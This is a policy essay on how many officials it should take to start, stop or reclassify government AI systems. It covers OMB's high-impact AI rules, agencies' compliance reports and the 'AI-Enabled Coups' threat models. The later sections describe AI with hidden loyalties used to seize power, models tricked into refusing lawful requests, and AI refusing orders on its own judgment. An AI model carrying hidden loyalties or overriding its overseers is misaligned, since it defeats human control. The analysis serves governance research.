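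If an AI system discovers that a warning of nuclear attack is false, it seems safer for it to alert people immediately and leave the order to stop a launch to them. A system allowed to stop a launch but not start one could hold back weapons faster than a president could. But an enemy would gain enormously from a halt, and could try to deceive the system into ordering one during a war. A stop would also mostly affect weapons that had not yet left, because a nuclear missile cannot be recalled after launch.

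The policy requires a human decision but doesn't specify how many people must make it. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the start threshold is one person, lower than the threshold for freezing a bank account in the seven-official example. The usual defence of sole authority is that a president might have only minutes before incoming missiles struck. That argument is much weaker for a first strike, when there may be days to consult others.

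### What OMB requires for high-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most other federal uses of AI. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that many uses meet this definition, including decisions about benefits, the identification of criminal suspects and the safety functions of critical infrastructure. It exempts AI in national security systems.

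Before an agency can use high-impact AI, it must test the system and assess its effects. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and one person must sign to accept the risk. The reviewer can raise concerns but has no veto, so the start threshold is in effect one signature. This is low by the table's standards for a system that could lead to someone's arrest, though a judge may still have to approve the arrest.

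The stopping rule is stronger on paper. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The word "safely" matters for essential services such as ambulance dispatch. The agency must also have a plan to suspend a system that performs badly, and must end its use if it can't reduce the risk enough. A suspended system can resume once the agency has brought it into compliance, and no vote is required.

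An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This lets an essential service keep running, but it also lets one official set aside a safeguard. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary.

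Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using systems that fell short. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. But the Environmental Protection Agency was still using a high-impact system that didn't meet all the requirements, and NASA had not completed an independent review of a high-impact system. At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were still using systems they should have stopped. A default stop that depends on an agency's paperwork takes effect only if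 someone at the agency acts on it.

The duty to discontinue could help officials shut down an AI system that audits them. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to recommend disciplinary action against employees, and an auditing system could meet that criterion. Officials could let the system's impact assessment go out of date and then cite OMB's rule as the reason to switch it off. If an oversight system's paperwork is missing, there should be an outside review while the system keeps recording.

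### Recommendations against AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power and describes three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on. A small group could gain sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning or attacking computer networks.

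"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent groups test them for hidden loyalties. It says that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It also recommends more oversight by the legislature and rules that prevent government AI from serving partisan interests.

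These recommendations make a coup harder to start by dividing the power to give orders. They do not specify how many people it should take to stop a system already being misused, or to restart it. Suppose a government follows the advice and has four commanders each direct a quarter of its armed drones, and one of them attacks the parliament. Dividing the force limits the attack, but it does not provide a way to end it unless another commander can halt those drones.

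If any commander can halt any other's drones, a single plotter can disable the three quarters of the drones that would defend the parliament. If each commander has a 20% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of the four is a plotter is 59%. If a halt requires two of the other three commanders, one plotter can't disable anyone's drones alone, and the chance of at least two plotters is 18%. But requiring two commanders also slows the response to a real attack. If each of the three loyal commanders has a 60% chance of acting, at least one acts 94% of the time, but at least two act only 65% of the time.

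An AI system that refuses unlawful orders could stop some attacks without any vote, which would be valuable when every human holder has joined the plot. But the system must identify the order as unlawful, and outsiders can trick AI models into refusing lawful requests.

Recent US policy puts more weight on obedience. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires national security AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and to operate under law and policy, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The memorandum also seeks contract terms that prevent suppliers from disabling the systems. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) adds that it orders an update of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive so that AI follows the chain of command. Such obedience protects against a rogue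 system or a mutinous junior officer, but not against plotters at the top of the chain, unless the requirement to follow the law takes priority and someone else can enforce it.

### Who decides what a function is

A serious objection to setting thresholds by function is that whoever classifies the functions controls the thresholds. An official who can't get five votes for a mass arrest could call it a "temporary safety measure", which needs only one vote. Using the earlier figures, an outside enemy has a six-in-a-million chance of controlling five of the seven officials. If one particular official can change the label, the enemy needs to control only that official, and the chance rises to 5%, more than 8,000 times as high.

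OMB's rules give agencies this kind of discretion. An agency official can decide that a use on OMB's list isn't high-impact, as long as the official documents the decision for the chief AI officer, who can reverse it. Around the April 2026 deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two AI assistants, FedScoop reports. Those changes may well have been correct, since a records system or an office assistant is seldom used to decide anyone's rights, but they show how easily an agency can remove a safeguard by changing a label.

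Hiring is a harder case. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including helping to evaluate applicants. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that the AI's output isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record, but the use is high-impact if officials simply approve the output. The label depends on how carefully officials review the record, and their care can decline after the agency has chosen the label. Michigan's 44% error rate in cases with some human involvement is a reason not to assume that a person's participation amounts to a review.

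Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, objects that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be labeled high-impact. For instance, an AI summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could determine the outcome even if an official makes the decision.

Definitions can also exclude whole systems. OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A federal system built like MiDAS, which relied largely on fixed rules, might therefore not count as AI, although it would do the same damage. DiNapoli's example of adaptive cruise control shows that whoever defines a decision can also choose how to describe the human's role in it. In the same car, the driver is part of the decision if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only a supervisor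 if it covers just speed and distance.

A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the defence secretary designate "high-consequence" military uses of AI. It lists examples, including nuclear command, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so a secretary would find it harder to leave those out. For any other use, the secretary would both run the department and decide which of its systems need extra safeguards.

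Legislators can reduce the danger by defining functions by their effects, such as taking away someone's liberty or income, and by holding any change of label to the threshold it would remove. If a new label would let one official approve what used to need five, five should have to approve the new label. The new label should also apply only to future actions and take effect after a delay, so that a court or another outside body has time to object.

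Letting any one official move a system into a stricter category can be risky, because stricter rules for starting can come with weaker protection against stopping. Officials under investigation could reclassify an auditing system as mass surveillance, because it reads their messages, and then switch it off using the 1-of-7 stop that suits surveillance. Switching off an auditor requires five votes and the outside body's consent, so under the rule just described, this reclassification would require the same. A president could still try to avoid these requirements by declaring the system part of national security, which OMB's rules do not cover, so the outside body must have the legal power and security clearance to examine that claim.
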